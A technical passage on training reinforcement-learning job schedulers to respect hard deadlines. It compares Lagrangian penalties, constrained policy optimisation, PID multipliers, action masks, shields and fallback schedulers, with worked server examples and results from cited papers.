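No policy in this run has a miss rate of 5%, but one is easy to calculate. If the server abandons a share *q* of large hard jobs and a share *s* of small ones, it completes 6.6 + 0.7*q* + 2.7*s* jobs per window and its miss rate is 0.1*q* + 0.9*s*. As with the 10% limit earlier, the best policy reaches the limit by abandoning only large hard jobs. It abandons half of them at random and completes 6.95 jobs per window. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the general version of this calculation, a linear program whose variables are how often the policy takes each action in each state.

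The Lagrangian finds the right penalty and the right throughput. At λ = 7 the upper bound is 6.6 + 7 × 0.05 = 6.95, exactly what the best policy achieves. But at that penalty, as with a fixed weight of 7, a policy earns the same score whether it abandons all large jobs, none of them, or any share in between. At any other penalty, abandoning half of them scores worse than one of the extremes. A designer who stops the run and keeps the latest policy gets a miss rate of either 10% or zero, depending on the update at which the run stopped.

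### Keeping the average at 5%

One solution is to save the two policies that the run alternates between and toss a coin at the start of each window to choose between them. The average miss rate is then 5% and the throughput 6.95. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) explain that averaging over all the policies from such a run recovers the optimum in general, but that storing a long sequence of neural networks is impractical.

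Their own solution is to keep adjusting the multiplier, λ, after training, according to what happens in use. They add λ to the policy's inputs and train the policy on many values of λ, so that a single network contains the best policy for each value.

Suppose the server updates λ after every window, again with a step size of 2. A miss raises λ by 1.9 and a window without a miss lowers it by 0.1. If λ is just below 7 when a large job arrives, the server abandons the job and λ jumps to about 8.9. For roughly the next 19 windows the server finishes every hard job, until λ has fallen below 7 again. λ therefore reflects how many misses the server has used. Since λ stays within a bounded range, its rises and falls must balance over time, which requires a miss in one window in twenty.

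Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the long-run average satisfies the constraint with probability one. They also prove that the long-run reward is within η*D*²/2 of the best possible, where *D* is the largest amount by which a single step can differ from the required average. In this example *D* is 0.95, so η = 2 allows a loss of up to 0.9 jobs per window. Setting η = 0.1 reduces that limit to 0.045, but λ responds much more slowly. The theorem covers only long-run averages, so it does not limit misses in any particular hour.

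### When the limit is zero

With *B* = 0, the change in λ is 2*M*, which is never negative. The multiplier goes from 0 to 2 to 4, then climbs by 0.2 per update until it stops at 7.2, where the policy finishes every hard job. It doesn't oscillate, and no random policy is needed, because only a miss rate of zero satisfies the limit.

The multiplier stops rising as soon as the policy stops missing deadlines, which leaves it barely above the break-even weight. Freezing it there has the same drawbacks as choosing a fixed weight just above break-even. The policy learns slowly, and it may abandon jobs larger than those it trained on.

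Policies usually take some random actions during training to explore. If these cause 0.1% of hard jobs to miss their deadlines, the penalty λ rises by 0.002 per update and never comes down, so a million updates add 2,000. The training program can avoid this by turning exploration off when it measures the miss rate.

Rare misses are harder to handle because they need a higher weight and also raise λ more slowly. In the earlier example of a fault that causes one miss in 10,000 windows, the policy won't use three slots per window for a check until the weight exceeds 30,000. With a step size of 2, that fault raises λ by an average of 0.0002 per update, so reaching 30,000 takes about 150 million updates.

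Large multipliers also make training unstable. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) trained robots to reach a required level of reward with as little control effort as possible. Since an untrained robot fails the requirement, λ can grow very large before the robot learns the task. They therefore changed the relative weights of the two terms while keeping the total bounded. The equivalent for the scheduler is to use (throughput − λ × misses) / (1 + λ) as the score. This keeps scores in a fixed range, but at λ = 30,000 an ordinary job adds about 0.00003 points.

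Some of the theory also excludes a limit of zero missed deadlines. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues assume that some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare, which is impossible under a zero limit because no policy can miss fewer than zero deadlines. To use their guarantee, a designer has to allow at least a small miss rate.

### Learned and fixed penalties on six robots

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) uses the basic loop with three learning speeds. The critic, a network that estimates the penalized return from each state, learns fastest. The policy changes more slowly, and the multiplier changes slowest so that the policy has time to respond to each new value.

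Their method also trains the critic on discounted penalties, which are easier to learn, but updates λ using the original constraint, measured over complete runs. A designer can therefore limit the undiscounted miss rate while still training on discounted penalties. Tessler and colleagues prove that the process converges to a policy within the limit if, among other conditions, gradual improvement on the discounted penalty can never get stuck at a policy outside the limit. This condition fails in an overloaded system, where even the lowest possible miss rate is too high. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the policy will have the highest return.

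Tessler and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robots that had to move forward while keeping average torque below 25%. They compared it with fixed penalties of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. The table shows torque, then reward, for the two largest fixed penalties and the learned one.

| Robot | Fixed penalty of 0.1 | Fixed penalty of 100 | Learned multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 32.8%, 16.5 | 2.4%, 11.7 | 24.0%, 72.7 |
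| Walker | 13.6%, 823.5 | 17.8%, 266.1 | 25.2%, 591.6 |
| Hopper | 15.7%, 865.9 | 14.3%, 329.4 | 26.0%, 1,138.5 |
| Humanoid | 28.5%, 1,151.8 | 30.5%, 119.4 | 24.3%, 606.1 |
| Half-cheetah | 13.9%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 26.7%, 1,547.1 |
| Ant | 16.6%, 1,012.2 | 16.7%, 957.2 | 15.2%, 1,031.5 |

A fixed penalty doesn't carry over from one robot to another. At 0.1, two robots used too much torque, while the half-cheetah earned almost nothing. The learned multiplier brought torque near or below the limit on every robot, with three ending slightly above it. It did badly on the walker, which earned more than five times as much (3,364) with no penalty at all, while using 24.6% torque. The fixed penalties differ from one another by at least a factor of 1,000, so the test doesn't show how the method compares with a carefully tuned fixed weight.

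### Limiting each update

If the multiplier adjusts slowly, training passes through many policies that break the limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) proposed an algorithm, CPO, that tries to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit. At each update, CPO looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit and that stay inside a *trust region*, meaning that their action probabilities differ only slightly, on average, from those of the old policy.

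Both estimates use states that the old policy visited, so the program can test a new policy without running it. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the estimates match the true value and slope at the current policy. They become less reliable further from that policy, which is why CPO needs the trust region.

CPO can find the randomized policy that no fixed penalty makes the unique optimum. Suppose the server makes one choice per window and training starts from a policy that nearly always finishes the hard job. The choice doesn't affect later windows, so CPO's estimates are exact apart from sampling error. Each update makes the policy abandon a few more large jobs until the miss rate reaches 5%, when the cost condition prevents any further increase.

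In longer problems, a new policy may reach states that the old one rarely visited, and its true cost may exceed the estimate. Achiam and colleagues prove that the expected discounted cost after an update is at most

*B + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².*

Here *B* is the cost limit, δ is the size of the trust region, and ε is the largest change in expected cost, across all states, from taking one action from the new policy and following the old policy afterwards.

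This bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it permits a discounted cost of 140 above the limit. If a scheduler can miss at most one deadline per step, missing one at every step forever has a discounted cost of only 100. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that keeps the original limit exactly if the first policy satisfies it, but its steps are very small when γ is close to 1. CPO takes larger steps and gives up that guarantee. An untrained scheduler usually breaks the limit, so the exact version would have to start from a policy like EDF.

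### Correcting the multiplier's delay

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the oscillation of λ with control theory. The standard update adds up all past differences between the miss rate and the limit, which engineers call integral control. λ therefore keeps growing as long as the policy misses too often, and peaks just as the miss rate gets back to the limit. The high λ then pushes the miss rate well below the limit. The policy stays too cautious until λ has fallen again, and by then the miss rate is about to overshoot the limit.

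The server example shows this if the policy changes gradually. Suppose the policy finishes every small job and abandons large ones with probability *p*, using the logistic form from the first section. In windows with large jobs, the slope of its return is (7 − λ)*p*(1 − *p*), while λ changes in proportion to 0.1*p* − 0.05. Both are zero at λ = 7 and *p* = ½, the constrained optimum. From any other starting point, with very small steps, *p* and λ circle this point without getting closer.

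Stooke and colleagues add two terms to the multiplier:

*λ = K_I × (sum of past excesses) + K_P × (current excess) + K_D × (latest change in the excess).*

The excess is the miss rate minus the limit, and the designer chooses the three constants *K*. The second term reacts immediately when the miss rate crosses the limit in either direction. The third term raises λ while the miss rate is rising, even before it reaches the limit, but Stooke and colleagues warn that this term may cause instability. In the server example, adding the second term turns the circles into an inward spiral, so the policy settles at abandoning half of the large jobs.

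The length of the delay depends on how quickly the policy can relearn. After about 382,000 batches of experience in one of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' runs, λ crossed the point where the policy should have changed, but the policy didn't change until about 390,000.

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, address the delay by increasing the penalty temporarily whenever the policy exceeds the limit. The effective multiplier is

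*λ + α × excess / (‖∇g‖² + a small constant).*

The factor α is between 0 and 1, and ‖∇*g*‖ measures how strongly the cost responds to small changes in the policy's parameters. The extra penalty gets smaller as this response gets stronger, to avoid overshooting. It disappears when the policy is within the limit, so the constrained problem keeps the same solutions.

Belouadah and colleagues tested 12 methods on nine simulated control tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five training runs per method. The table gives the return, then the cost, for four methods on five of the tasks.

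| Task | Plain multiplier | PID multiplier | CPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 6,415, 25.5 | 6,417, 26.4 | 6,213, 18.3 | 6,497, 18.0 |
| Hopper | 607, 22.6 | 1,579, 21.4 | 1,639, 28.1 | 1,692, 7.1 |
| CarButton | 0.52, 25.8 | −1.36, 32.7 | 0.85, 33.3 | 0.70, 23.4 |
| CarGoal | 27.7, 26.8 | 6.2, 24.6 | 26.7, 27.4 | 27.1, 24.0 |
| PointGoal | 21.8, 22.0 | 6.4, 25.1 | 22.6, 26.9 | 23.8, 23.7 |

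CSPO kept its average cost within the limit on all nine tasks and had the best return of any compliant method on the four navigation tasks. On HalfCheetah, its return was 2,008, while the PID method reached 2,798 and also stayed within the limit. The PID method did poorly on the navigation tasks, although Stooke and colleagues had reported that it achieved the best results to date on a similar set of tasks. These rankings may depend heavily on tuning, since Belouadah and colleagues set α to 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation.

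Belouadah and colleagues also point out that their correction depends on accurate estimates of the cost's slope. These estimates become noisy when costs are sparse or change abruptly, and the costs of missed deadlines are both sparse and abrupt. If the gradually changing server policy abandons large jobs with probability 0.9, the slope is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009, and with α = 0.3 the formula adds about 150 to the multiplier. At a probability of 0.99 it adds about 15,000, compared with a break-even weight of 7. They clip and smooth the correction to keep it stable, so in a scheduler the clipping limit may matter more than the formula.

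### Constraints or penalties

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that a constraint can express more than a penalty whose weight is found automatically, and give an example with three locations. From the base, a robot must move to site 1 or site 2. From either site, it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves at random solves the problem, since the robot then spends exactly a third of its time in each place.

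A weighted reward could replace the requirements, giving the robot 1 per step at the base, λ₁ at site 1 and λ₂ at site 2. If both weights are below 1, the robot returns to the base at every opportunity and spends half its time there. If λ₁ is above both 1 and λ₂, it goes to site 1 and never leaves. If both weights equal 1, every policy earns the same reward. No choice of weights leads the robot to the solution, for the same reason that no weight makes the server abandon exactly half of the large jobs.

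A fixed penalty can work well when the designer wants a limit on each run and the policy can observe its cost so far. Jiang and colleagues add that cost to the state and penalize only the runs that exceed the limit. Suppose an episode of the server example lasts 100 windows, and the policy may miss five deadlines without penalty but loses 8 points for each further miss. If it observes how many deadlines it has missed and how many windows remain, the best policy can abandon five large jobs and finish the others. It completes about 6.95 jobs per window, as many as the random policy, and never misses more than five deadlines in an episode. The random policy, whose miss rate averages 5%, misses more than five in about 38% of episodes.

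Jiang and colleagues also calculate how large the penalty must be to keep the average cost within its limit. For single windows with a 5% limit, their formula gives (10 − 6.6)/0.05 = 68. A weight of 68 satisfies the limit, but the resulting policy never misses and completes only 6.6 jobs. With a limit of zero, the formula divides by zero, so it gives no finite weight.

If some policy never misses the deadline and the problem has finitely many states, actions and time steps, the break-even ratios described earlier still give a finite penalty weight. This is because there are only finitely many deterministic policies to compare, and a random policy's score is an average of theirs. The example with three locations therefore doesn't rule out a fixed penalty for a hard deadline, but finding the weight and learning from it are difficult.

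Jiang and colleagues also claim that their method assigns blame more precisely, because Lagrangian methods penalize an expected cost, averaged over many runs. This seems overstated, since in the basic Lagrangian loop the policy loses λ points at the step where a miss occurs, as it would with a fixed weight. The advantage of their method is that the policy observes how much of its allowance is left. In their main grid test, both of their algorithms satisfied the cost limit after 1,000 episodes and two earlier constrained methods exceeded it, but neither of those earlier methods was the basic Lagrangian loop. Their algorithms also change the penalty during training, multiplying it by 0.95 whenever the highest recent cost is below the limit, until it reaches a floor.

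Other results support putting the cost into the state. *Saute RL* (2022) does this on a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal. With this approach, the average cost during training was 0.22, compared with 13.7 for a PID multiplier and 16.8 for CPO. In the worst 1% of episodes, the PID multiplier's cost was at least 83. The reward with this approach was 2.81, slightly below the 2.91 of the other two methods.

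Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, defend penalties on practical grounds. Constrained methods often train a separate network to predict future costs. If a cost appears only after something has gone wrong, the network needs many failures to learn from. Marchesini and colleagues instead sample situations close to a dangerous one, count how often the policy would choose the unsafe action and use that share as the penalty. This greatly reduced unsafe behavior in their robot navigation tests. A scheduler could similarly check what the policy would do at slightly different values of slack, though the designer has to know which actions are unsafe.

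They also argue that a penalty can leave the original problem's best policy unchanged, because it doesn't rule out any policies. This would be a defect for the server, since the best policy without a penalty misses every hard deadline.

### Misses during training and for single jobs

If each update in the run with a 5% limit uses 1,000 windows, the policies miss 2,000 deadlines in the first two updates and another 3,200 before λ reaches 7. These misses are harmless in a simulator but would be unacceptable on a real server, and a slower multiplier would cause more of them. Stooke and colleagues note that proofs of convergence rely on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy, so many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

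Even with CSPO, policies that exceeded the limit took several rounds of training to recover. On the humanoid task, they took an average of 2.3 rounds where the cost responded weakly to changes in the policy and 6.2 where it responded strongly.

The limit also applies to an average over jobs. Under the best policy with a 5% limit, a large job has a 50% chance of missing its deadline. Bohez and colleagues let the multiplier depend on the state, using a neural network that gives similar values to similar states. In the server example, this would allow a separate multiplier for each job size. If each size has its own 5% limit, the multipliers settle around 3 for small jobs and 7 for large ones, and the best policy completes 6.77 jobs per window. This is fairer to large jobs, but each limit still applies only to the average within a size. Bohez and colleagues' requirement for each state also applies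 to an average, taken over the policy's random actions and what follows them.

A limit of zero rules out misses in theory. In practice, training estimates the miss rate from a finite number of windows and represents the policy with a neural network, which the convergence proofs may not cover. Marchesini and colleagues say it is unclear how to provide guarantees for methods that learn without a model of the environment, including constrained methods and their own. A multiplier that has stopped rising shows only that recent batches contained no misses, so a hard deadline still needs a separate check on the policy's actions.

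## Enforcing deadlines outside the reward

An enforcement layer prevents missed deadlines by checking each action before it takes effect and blocking any that could lead to a miss. The reward then only has to rank schedules that meet every hard deadline. Kushwaha and colleagues note that constraints that must hold at every step are hard to learn, and that designers often enforce them with external mechanisms such as safety filters.

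### The deadline mask

An action mask is a filter that removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. For one server that can interrupt its jobs, a deadline mask runs these steps in every slot:

1. List every admitted hard job with the time left to its deadline and the most work it could still need, which is its worst-case run-time minus the time already served.
2. For each action open to the policy, including staying idle, work out what the list would look like one slot later.
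3. Test whether EDF could finish every job on that new list. Take the jobs in order of deadline, add each job's remaining work to that of the jobs before it, and check that the total fits in the time left to its deadline.
4. Remove the action if any of these checks fails.
5. Let the policy choose among the remaining actions.

The totals matter because jobs that each have slack can still compete for the same slots. Suppose job A needs 3 more slots and is due in 5, while job B needs 4 and is due in 7. Each has slack, but together they need all 7 slots. The mask therefore removes ordinary jobs and idling but leaves both A and B, since either can take the next slot without causing a miss.

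If the server must also serve future hard jobs, such as periodic control tasks, step 3 has to simulate EDF with those jobs arriving as early as possible. The simulation can stop at the first moment when no hard jobs are waiting, provided the whole task set passed a feasibility test beforehand.

In the server example, the mask allows six ordinary jobs in a window with a small hard job. The slack is then zero, so the policy can choose only the hard job in slots 7 to 10. With a large hard job, the mask allows two ordinary jobs and then forces the hard job for eight slots. A policy that never idles completes 7 jobs in the first case and 3 in the second, averaging 6.6 per window, and misses no deadlines. The reward can be plain throughput, with any discount factor and no penalty weight.

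The mask doesn't fix other faults in the reward. With the earlier bonus for each slot of work on the hard job, the policy could still restart a small job to collect more of the bonus, completing one job per window instead of seven. A mask blocks only what it tests for, and this one tests only for missed deadlines.

### Why a permitted action always remains

If EDF can finish all the hard jobs from the current state, it can still finish them after its next action, so that action passes the test. The same reasoning applies in the next slot. A job that takes less than its worst-case time only adds slack. As long as the admitted jobs were feasible at the start and new ones pass the same test, the mask always leaves at least one action.

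This argument holds only if the worst-case run-times are correct and the model includes everything that takes up the server's time. Some action must also remain safe, which is harder to prove in other systems. *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning* (2026) describes a scheduler that must keep the age of the latest received information below a limit. The paper derives the scheduler's filter from the equations for how that age changes. The filter guarantees no violations in the modeled state while the scheduler is still learning, provided a safe action exists at each step.

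Since EDF succeeds whenever any schedule can, the mask removes only actions that could cause a miss in the worst case. *Safe Learning for Near-Optimal Scheduling* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) calls a scheduler that allows every safe action the most general safe scheduler. To build it, a designer must know the deadlines, the possible run-times and the possible gaps between arrivals, but not how likely each run-time or gap is. Those probabilities can be learned later, while the mask keeps the hard jobs from missing their deadlines.

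### Shields, admission control and fallback

A *shield* is a separate checker that keeps a learned policy within a safety requirement. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield that can sit before the policy and supply a list of safe actions, which amounts to a mask, or sit after the policy and replace a chosen action only if that action is unsafe.

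Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield before training by treating the problem as a game between the controller and its environment. They find every state from which the controller can stay safe whatever the environment does, and the shield permits only actions that keep the system in those states. They compare this to a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge. For a deadline, the shield must act before the slack falls below zero, which can be many slots before the deadline itself.

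The model of the environment can be coarse, but it has to be conservative, meaning that it allows for everything the real system might do. A shield for the server needs the hard jobs' deadlines and worst-case work, but not the arrival rate of ordinary jobs.

In *Safety-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning in Job Scheduling*, Wang (2023) uses a safety guard that simulates only one step ahead and rejects an action if a job misses its deadline in the next state. If it rejects every action, it allows them all. In the server example, such a guard would make no difference until slot 10, and then only if the hard job needed exactly one more slot. With more work left, a miss would already be certain and the guard would allow any action. In Wang's simulations, with loads from 50% to 150% of capacity, the guard noticeably reduced misses. Wang concludes that the scheduler is safe in this scenario, but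 reducing misses is not enough for a hard deadline.

A designer who uses a mask must also decide how to redistribute the probability of the removed actions. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) gives the usual formula, which sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero and rescales the rest. If the policy gives an ordinary job 60%, job A 30% and job B 10%, and the mask removes the ordinary job, A gets 75% and B 25%. When no action is safe, the formula uses a default policy instead.

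A shield that overrides the policy needs a rule for choosing the replacement action. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) builds a shield that picks from the actions a mask would permit, and recommends keeping the policy's own choice whenever it is safe. For a scheduler, the action selected by earliest-deadline-first (EDF) scheduling is a natural replacement.

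Admission control applies the same test when a hard job arrives. The server accepts the job if EDF can still finish everything on the list with the new job added, and otherwise refuses it. A policy rewarded for throughput may then learn to cause refusals. Suppose a small hard job is waiting at the start of the window, and a second hard job, needing 2 slots and also due at slot 10, arrives at the start of slot 7. If the policy served the first hard job immediately, the server can accept the second and completes 6 jobs. If the policy served six ordinary jobs instead, the server must refuse the second hard job and completes 7 jobs. Neither choice misses a deadline, so only a limit on refusals discourages the policy from serving the ordinary jobs first.

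A *fallback scheduler* is a verified scheduler that takes over when the policy's proposal fails the check. It suits systems where the policy plans a whole stretch of time at once, or where an exact safety test would take too long. In *Shielded reinforcement learning for fault-tolerant scheduling in real-time systems*, Shi and Chen (2025) suggest limiting the policy to choosing which version of each task to run to reduce processor load, while the shield preserves the worst-case timing guarantees.

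Including a rule-based scheduler does not by itself guarantee that deadlines are met. Zhang and colleagues choose at random between their neural network and an expert rule, with probabilities that training adjusts. If the network performs badly, training raises the probability of using the rule. This protects against catastrophic failure, but nothing checks individual decisions against a deadline.

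### Masks and penalties compared

Busatto-Gaston and colleagues tested masks and penalties on the same scheduling problems. One preemptive processor serves a mix of hard and soft tasks with random job sizes and arrival times, and each late soft job incurs a cost. They trained a deep Q-learning scheduler for 10,000 steps in three ways: with a very high penalty for hard misses, with a mask that allows every safe action, and with a stricter shield that serves soft tasks only when no hard job is waiting. The table gives the average cost of soft misses over 600 steps.

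| Hard tasks, soft tasks | High penalty only | Mask | Hard tasks first, by EDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 (fixed arrivals) | 1.08 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 1, 3 | Missed a hard deadline | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2, 1 | Missed a hard deadline | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| 2, 5 | Missed a hard deadline | 2.39 | 2.48 |
| 3, 6 | Missed a hard deadline | 3.42 | 3.47 |
| 2, 10 | Missed a hard deadline | 1.42 | 1.6 |
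| 4, 12 | Missed a hard deadline | 2.68 | 2.87 |

After a short training run of 10,000 steps, the penalty alone failed to prevent hard misses in six of the eight systems. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues report that longer training and very high penalties did not make the policy safe either. In the other two systems, the penalty led to no observed hard misses but higher soft costs than the mask.

Serving hard tasks first usually performed slightly worse than the mask, because soft jobs with close deadlines had to wait even when the hard jobs had slack. The difference was small in the larger systems. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues favor serving hard tasks first when there are many of them, because computing the mask their way means exploring a set of states that grows exponentially with the number of tasks. The EDF test in step 3 avoids this exploration because it can directly determine whether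 a state is safe on one preemptive processor.

The penalty worked better with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures before each decision. With the penalty alone, the search had no recorded hard misses, but its soft costs were still higher than with the mask, at 2.1 against 1.2 in the largest system. The search took one to four minutes in the tested implementation, which is far too slow for most live schedulers.

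A mask can leave much of the choice between schedules to the reward. In one of their examples, a hard job and a soft job arrive together every three slots, both due within two slots. The hard job needs one slot, and the soft job needs one slot 40% of the time and two otherwise. A late soft job incurs a penalty of 10. Never serving the soft job gives an average penalty of 3.33 per slot, while giving it the one spare slot before its deadline reduces the average to 2. Both schedules are safe, so the mask permits both, and training has to find the better one.

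### Neural-network jobs on several accelerators

The scheduler by Blanco and colleagues protects hard deadlines on a more complicated system. It runs neural networks on six accelerators (chips built for this work) that differ in size and design. Some of a network's layers can start only after others finish, and the same layer takes different amounts of time on different accelerators. Hard jobs arrive periodically, and their layers can't be interrupted. Soft requests arrive at random from several clients, and a request interrupted partway through a layer loses its work on that layer.

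The EDF test no longer works, because fitting the total work into the total time doesn't guarantee a feasible schedule. Blanco and colleagues give the example of three jobs of length 6 on two identical processors with 10 units of time each. The jobs need 18 units and 20 are available, but neither processor can finish two of them. Deciding exactly whether such jobs fit is NP-hard.

They therefore prepare a reference schedule in advance, containing only the hard jobs and using worst-case run-times. A new hard task is admitted only if they can construct a new reference schedule that includes it. During operation, the policy proposes a schedule for the next stretch of time every 5 milliseconds. The safety layer accepts it if no hard layer is still running at the end of the stretch and four conditions hold:

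- Every hard layer runs on a suitable accelerator, without overlap, after the layers it depends on.
- Every hard job's final layers that finish in this stretch finish by the job's deadline.
- Every hard layer that the reference schedule would have completed by then is complete.
- No completed hard layer finishes later than the reference start time of an unfinished layer that depends on it.

If the proposal passes, the system could return to the reference schedule at the end of the stretch, skip the layers it has already completed, and still meet every hard deadline. The same holds after each later stretch, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how the policy chooses.

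If the proposal fails the test, the system runs the reference schedule for that stretch and discards the proposal's soft work. It also keeps each hard layer's full worst-case time reserved, even if the layer finishes early. The test is simple, but it can reject a safe proposal, and the system then loses some soft work unnecessarily.

For this reason, the reward still penalizes hard misses. In training, a hard miss loses 30 points, while a soft deadline earns 0.01 points if met and loses 0.11 if missed. Ignoring the smaller terms, one hard miss lowers the reward as much as missing 250 soft deadlines instead of meeting them. Blanco and colleagues found these values by grid search, choosing 30 so that a hard miss makes the total reward negative. The policy learns from the penalty to make proposals that pass the check, and Blanco and colleagues report a very low rate of fallback.

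No admitted hard job missed its deadline in the protected experiments. With a soft request arriving every 40 milliseconds on average, the scheduler met 98.29% of soft deadlines, compared with 96.75% for the best alternative. With a request every 10 milliseconds, it met 81.41%, compared with 59.50%. At this higher load, the worst-served client had 62.05% of its deadlines met, compared with 30.19% under the best alternative, but this was still below 70%, the lowest target clients could set.

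Blanco and colleagues put the same safety layer around the competing schedulers that had no guarantee of their own, so the comparison measures how well each scheduler uses the time left by the hard jobs. They adapted the competing methods to this system, although some were designed for simpler systems. The choice of reference schedule mattered little, since 20 alternatives gave soft results between 80.39% and 81.93%.

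They then switched the layer off at the higher load. The policy met 81.4% of soft deadlines, so the layer had almost no effect on those. It met 99.8% of hard deadlines, which means about one hard job in 500 was late. At that rate, a controller that runs ten hard jobs a second would miss a deadline roughly every 50 seconds.

### Training under a mask

Policy gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions, and masking changes those probabilities by removing some actions. The updates are still correct if the program computes them from the masked probabilities, as Huang and Ontañón (2020) proved in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*.

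A policy network normally gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. To mask an action, the program replaces its score with a very large negative number. For example, if four actions have equal scores, each has a probability of 25%, and masking one raises the other three to 33%. If the policy then takes one of these three and receives a return of 1, the update raises that action's score in proportion to 0.67 and lowers each of the other two in proportion to 0.33. The masked action's score doesn't change. This is the correct gradient for the policy that actually acts, which is the network and mask together.

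A common mistake is to choose actions with the mask but compute updates without it. Huang and Ontañón tried this in a simple strategy game about collecting resources. Final returns were similar to or better than those with correct masking, but the policy changed much more sharply between updates. On the largest map, the agent needed 49% of the available training steps to solve the task, compared with 18% with correct masking.

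They also compared masks with penalties for invalid actions. The policy reached a return of 40 on all four maps with a mask, but penalties matched this only on the smallest map with a penalty of 0.01. A penalty of 1 gave a return of zero on that map because it discouraged exploration. On the larger maps, no penalty produced a return above 1.

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) gives another explanation for the trouble with unmasked training. A neural network uses the same internal features for many states, so training that makes an action less likely in states where it is invalid can also suppress it in unvisited states where it is valid. Similarly, a scheduler penalized for serving ordinary jobs at zero slack might become less likely to serve them when there is plenty of slack.

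### When the layer is removed

A policy trained under a mask may depend on it. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the return fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to about 17 on the two largest. On the larger maps, the return was still far higher than that of policies trained with penalties.

The result could be worse for a scheduler, because an ordinary job served at zero slack earns a point, whereas an invalid move in the game achieves nothing. In the server example, the mask leaves only one action at zero slack. That action has a probability of 100% whatever the network's scores are, so those states do not update the network. With a discount factor below 1, the network does learn to serve ordinary jobs first whenever there is slack. If the mask is then removed, it will probably do the same at zero slack and miss the deadline.

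Shields that override the policy raise a similar problem, because the program must decide which action to credit with the outcome. Suppose the policy chooses an ordinary job at zero slack and the shield runs the hard job instead. If the program credits the policy's choice, ordinary and hard jobs appear equally good, and the policy doesn't learn to stop choosing ordinary ones. Crediting the action that ran works well for Q-learning, which can learn from actions the policy didn't choose, but the estimate for the ordinary job at zero slack never gets corrected. A policy gradient method would also need to account for the action not being sampled from the policy.

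Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the reward doesn't have to change to keep the system safe, since the shield corrects unsafe actions. A designer who wants the policy to rely less on the shield can subtract a small amount for every override. Unlike the penalty for a miss, this deduction doesn't require calculating a break-even value. The shield already prevents the ordinary job from earning its point, so any deduction above zero makes the hard job the better choice. The best policy under the original reward remains the best as long as the policy can observe what the shield uses to decide, because it can then avoid every deduction by choosing permitted actions itself.

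It also helps to train with the shield in place. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compares this with adding a shield only after training, on problems including a bouncing ball, cruise control and an oil pump. The policies trained with the shield performed better. A policy trained without it may rely on actions that the shield will later replace.

### Lost throughput

A deadline mask reduces throughput in the server example from 10 jobs per window to 6.6. The deadline itself causes this drop, since EDF and a penalty weight above 7 also give 6.6. The mask would reduce throughput further if it removed safe actions.

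Worst-case run-times seem likely to cause this. Suppose the hard job's size is unknown until it finishes, so the mask must reserve 8 slots for it. The mask then allows two ordinary jobs before forcing the hard job. If the hard job is small, it finishes in slot 6, and the server uses the remaining four slots for ordinary jobs, completing 7 jobs in total, as before. The mask has only changed the order, which matters if some of the ordinary jobs are urgent.

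Uncertainty about job sizes restricts admission control more. In the earlier case, each window has two hard jobs, and each job has a 90% chance of needing 4 slots and a 10% chance of needing 8. If job sizes are known on arrival, the server can guarantee both jobs in 81% of windows and one job in the rest. If they aren't, the two jobs could need 16 slots, so the server can guarantee only one. It can still run the other as a soft job, which finishes on time whenever both are small. The server completes an average of 1.81 hard jobs per window in either case, but when sizes are unknown, whoever submitted the second job has no guarantee.

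### Wrong run-times

The guarantee fails if a job can run longer than its stated worst case. Suppose a large job with a hard deadline needs 9 slots but the mask assumes 8. A policy that uses all the permitted slack serves two ordinary jobs first, and the large job finishes one slot late. Plain EDF would have started the large job immediately and finished it in slot 9. A mask can therefore be more fragile than EDF, because it lets the policy use the slack that would have covered the underestimate.

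The designer can keep some of that slack by adding a margin to the assumed run-times. With a margin of one slot, the mask allows only one ordinary job before the large job, which then finishes in slot 10 even if it needs 9 slots. If the large job needs only 8, another ordinary job runs in the last slot and throughput is unchanged. But too large a margin can block safe actions, and *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* warns that an inaccurate shield can discard even the best one.

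The model should also include the time the scheduler itself takes. Blanco and colleagues limit the policy's input to 64 layers so that its run-time has an upper bound. The policy takes 37.9 microseconds, or 0.76% of each 5-millisecond period, and the certified timing includes an allowance for all scheduling work. However, their layer run-times come from profiling, which can miss the true worst case. Their experiments had no hard misses, but the simulated jobs use the same profiled times, so the result doesn't show whether those times cover the worst case. They say the experiments confirm only that the program follows the certified procedure.

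### Overload

Even with a mask, a policy cannot meet every hard deadline if the jobs already accepted with such deadlines need more time than is available. Unless admission control prevents this, the designer has to weaken the requirement.

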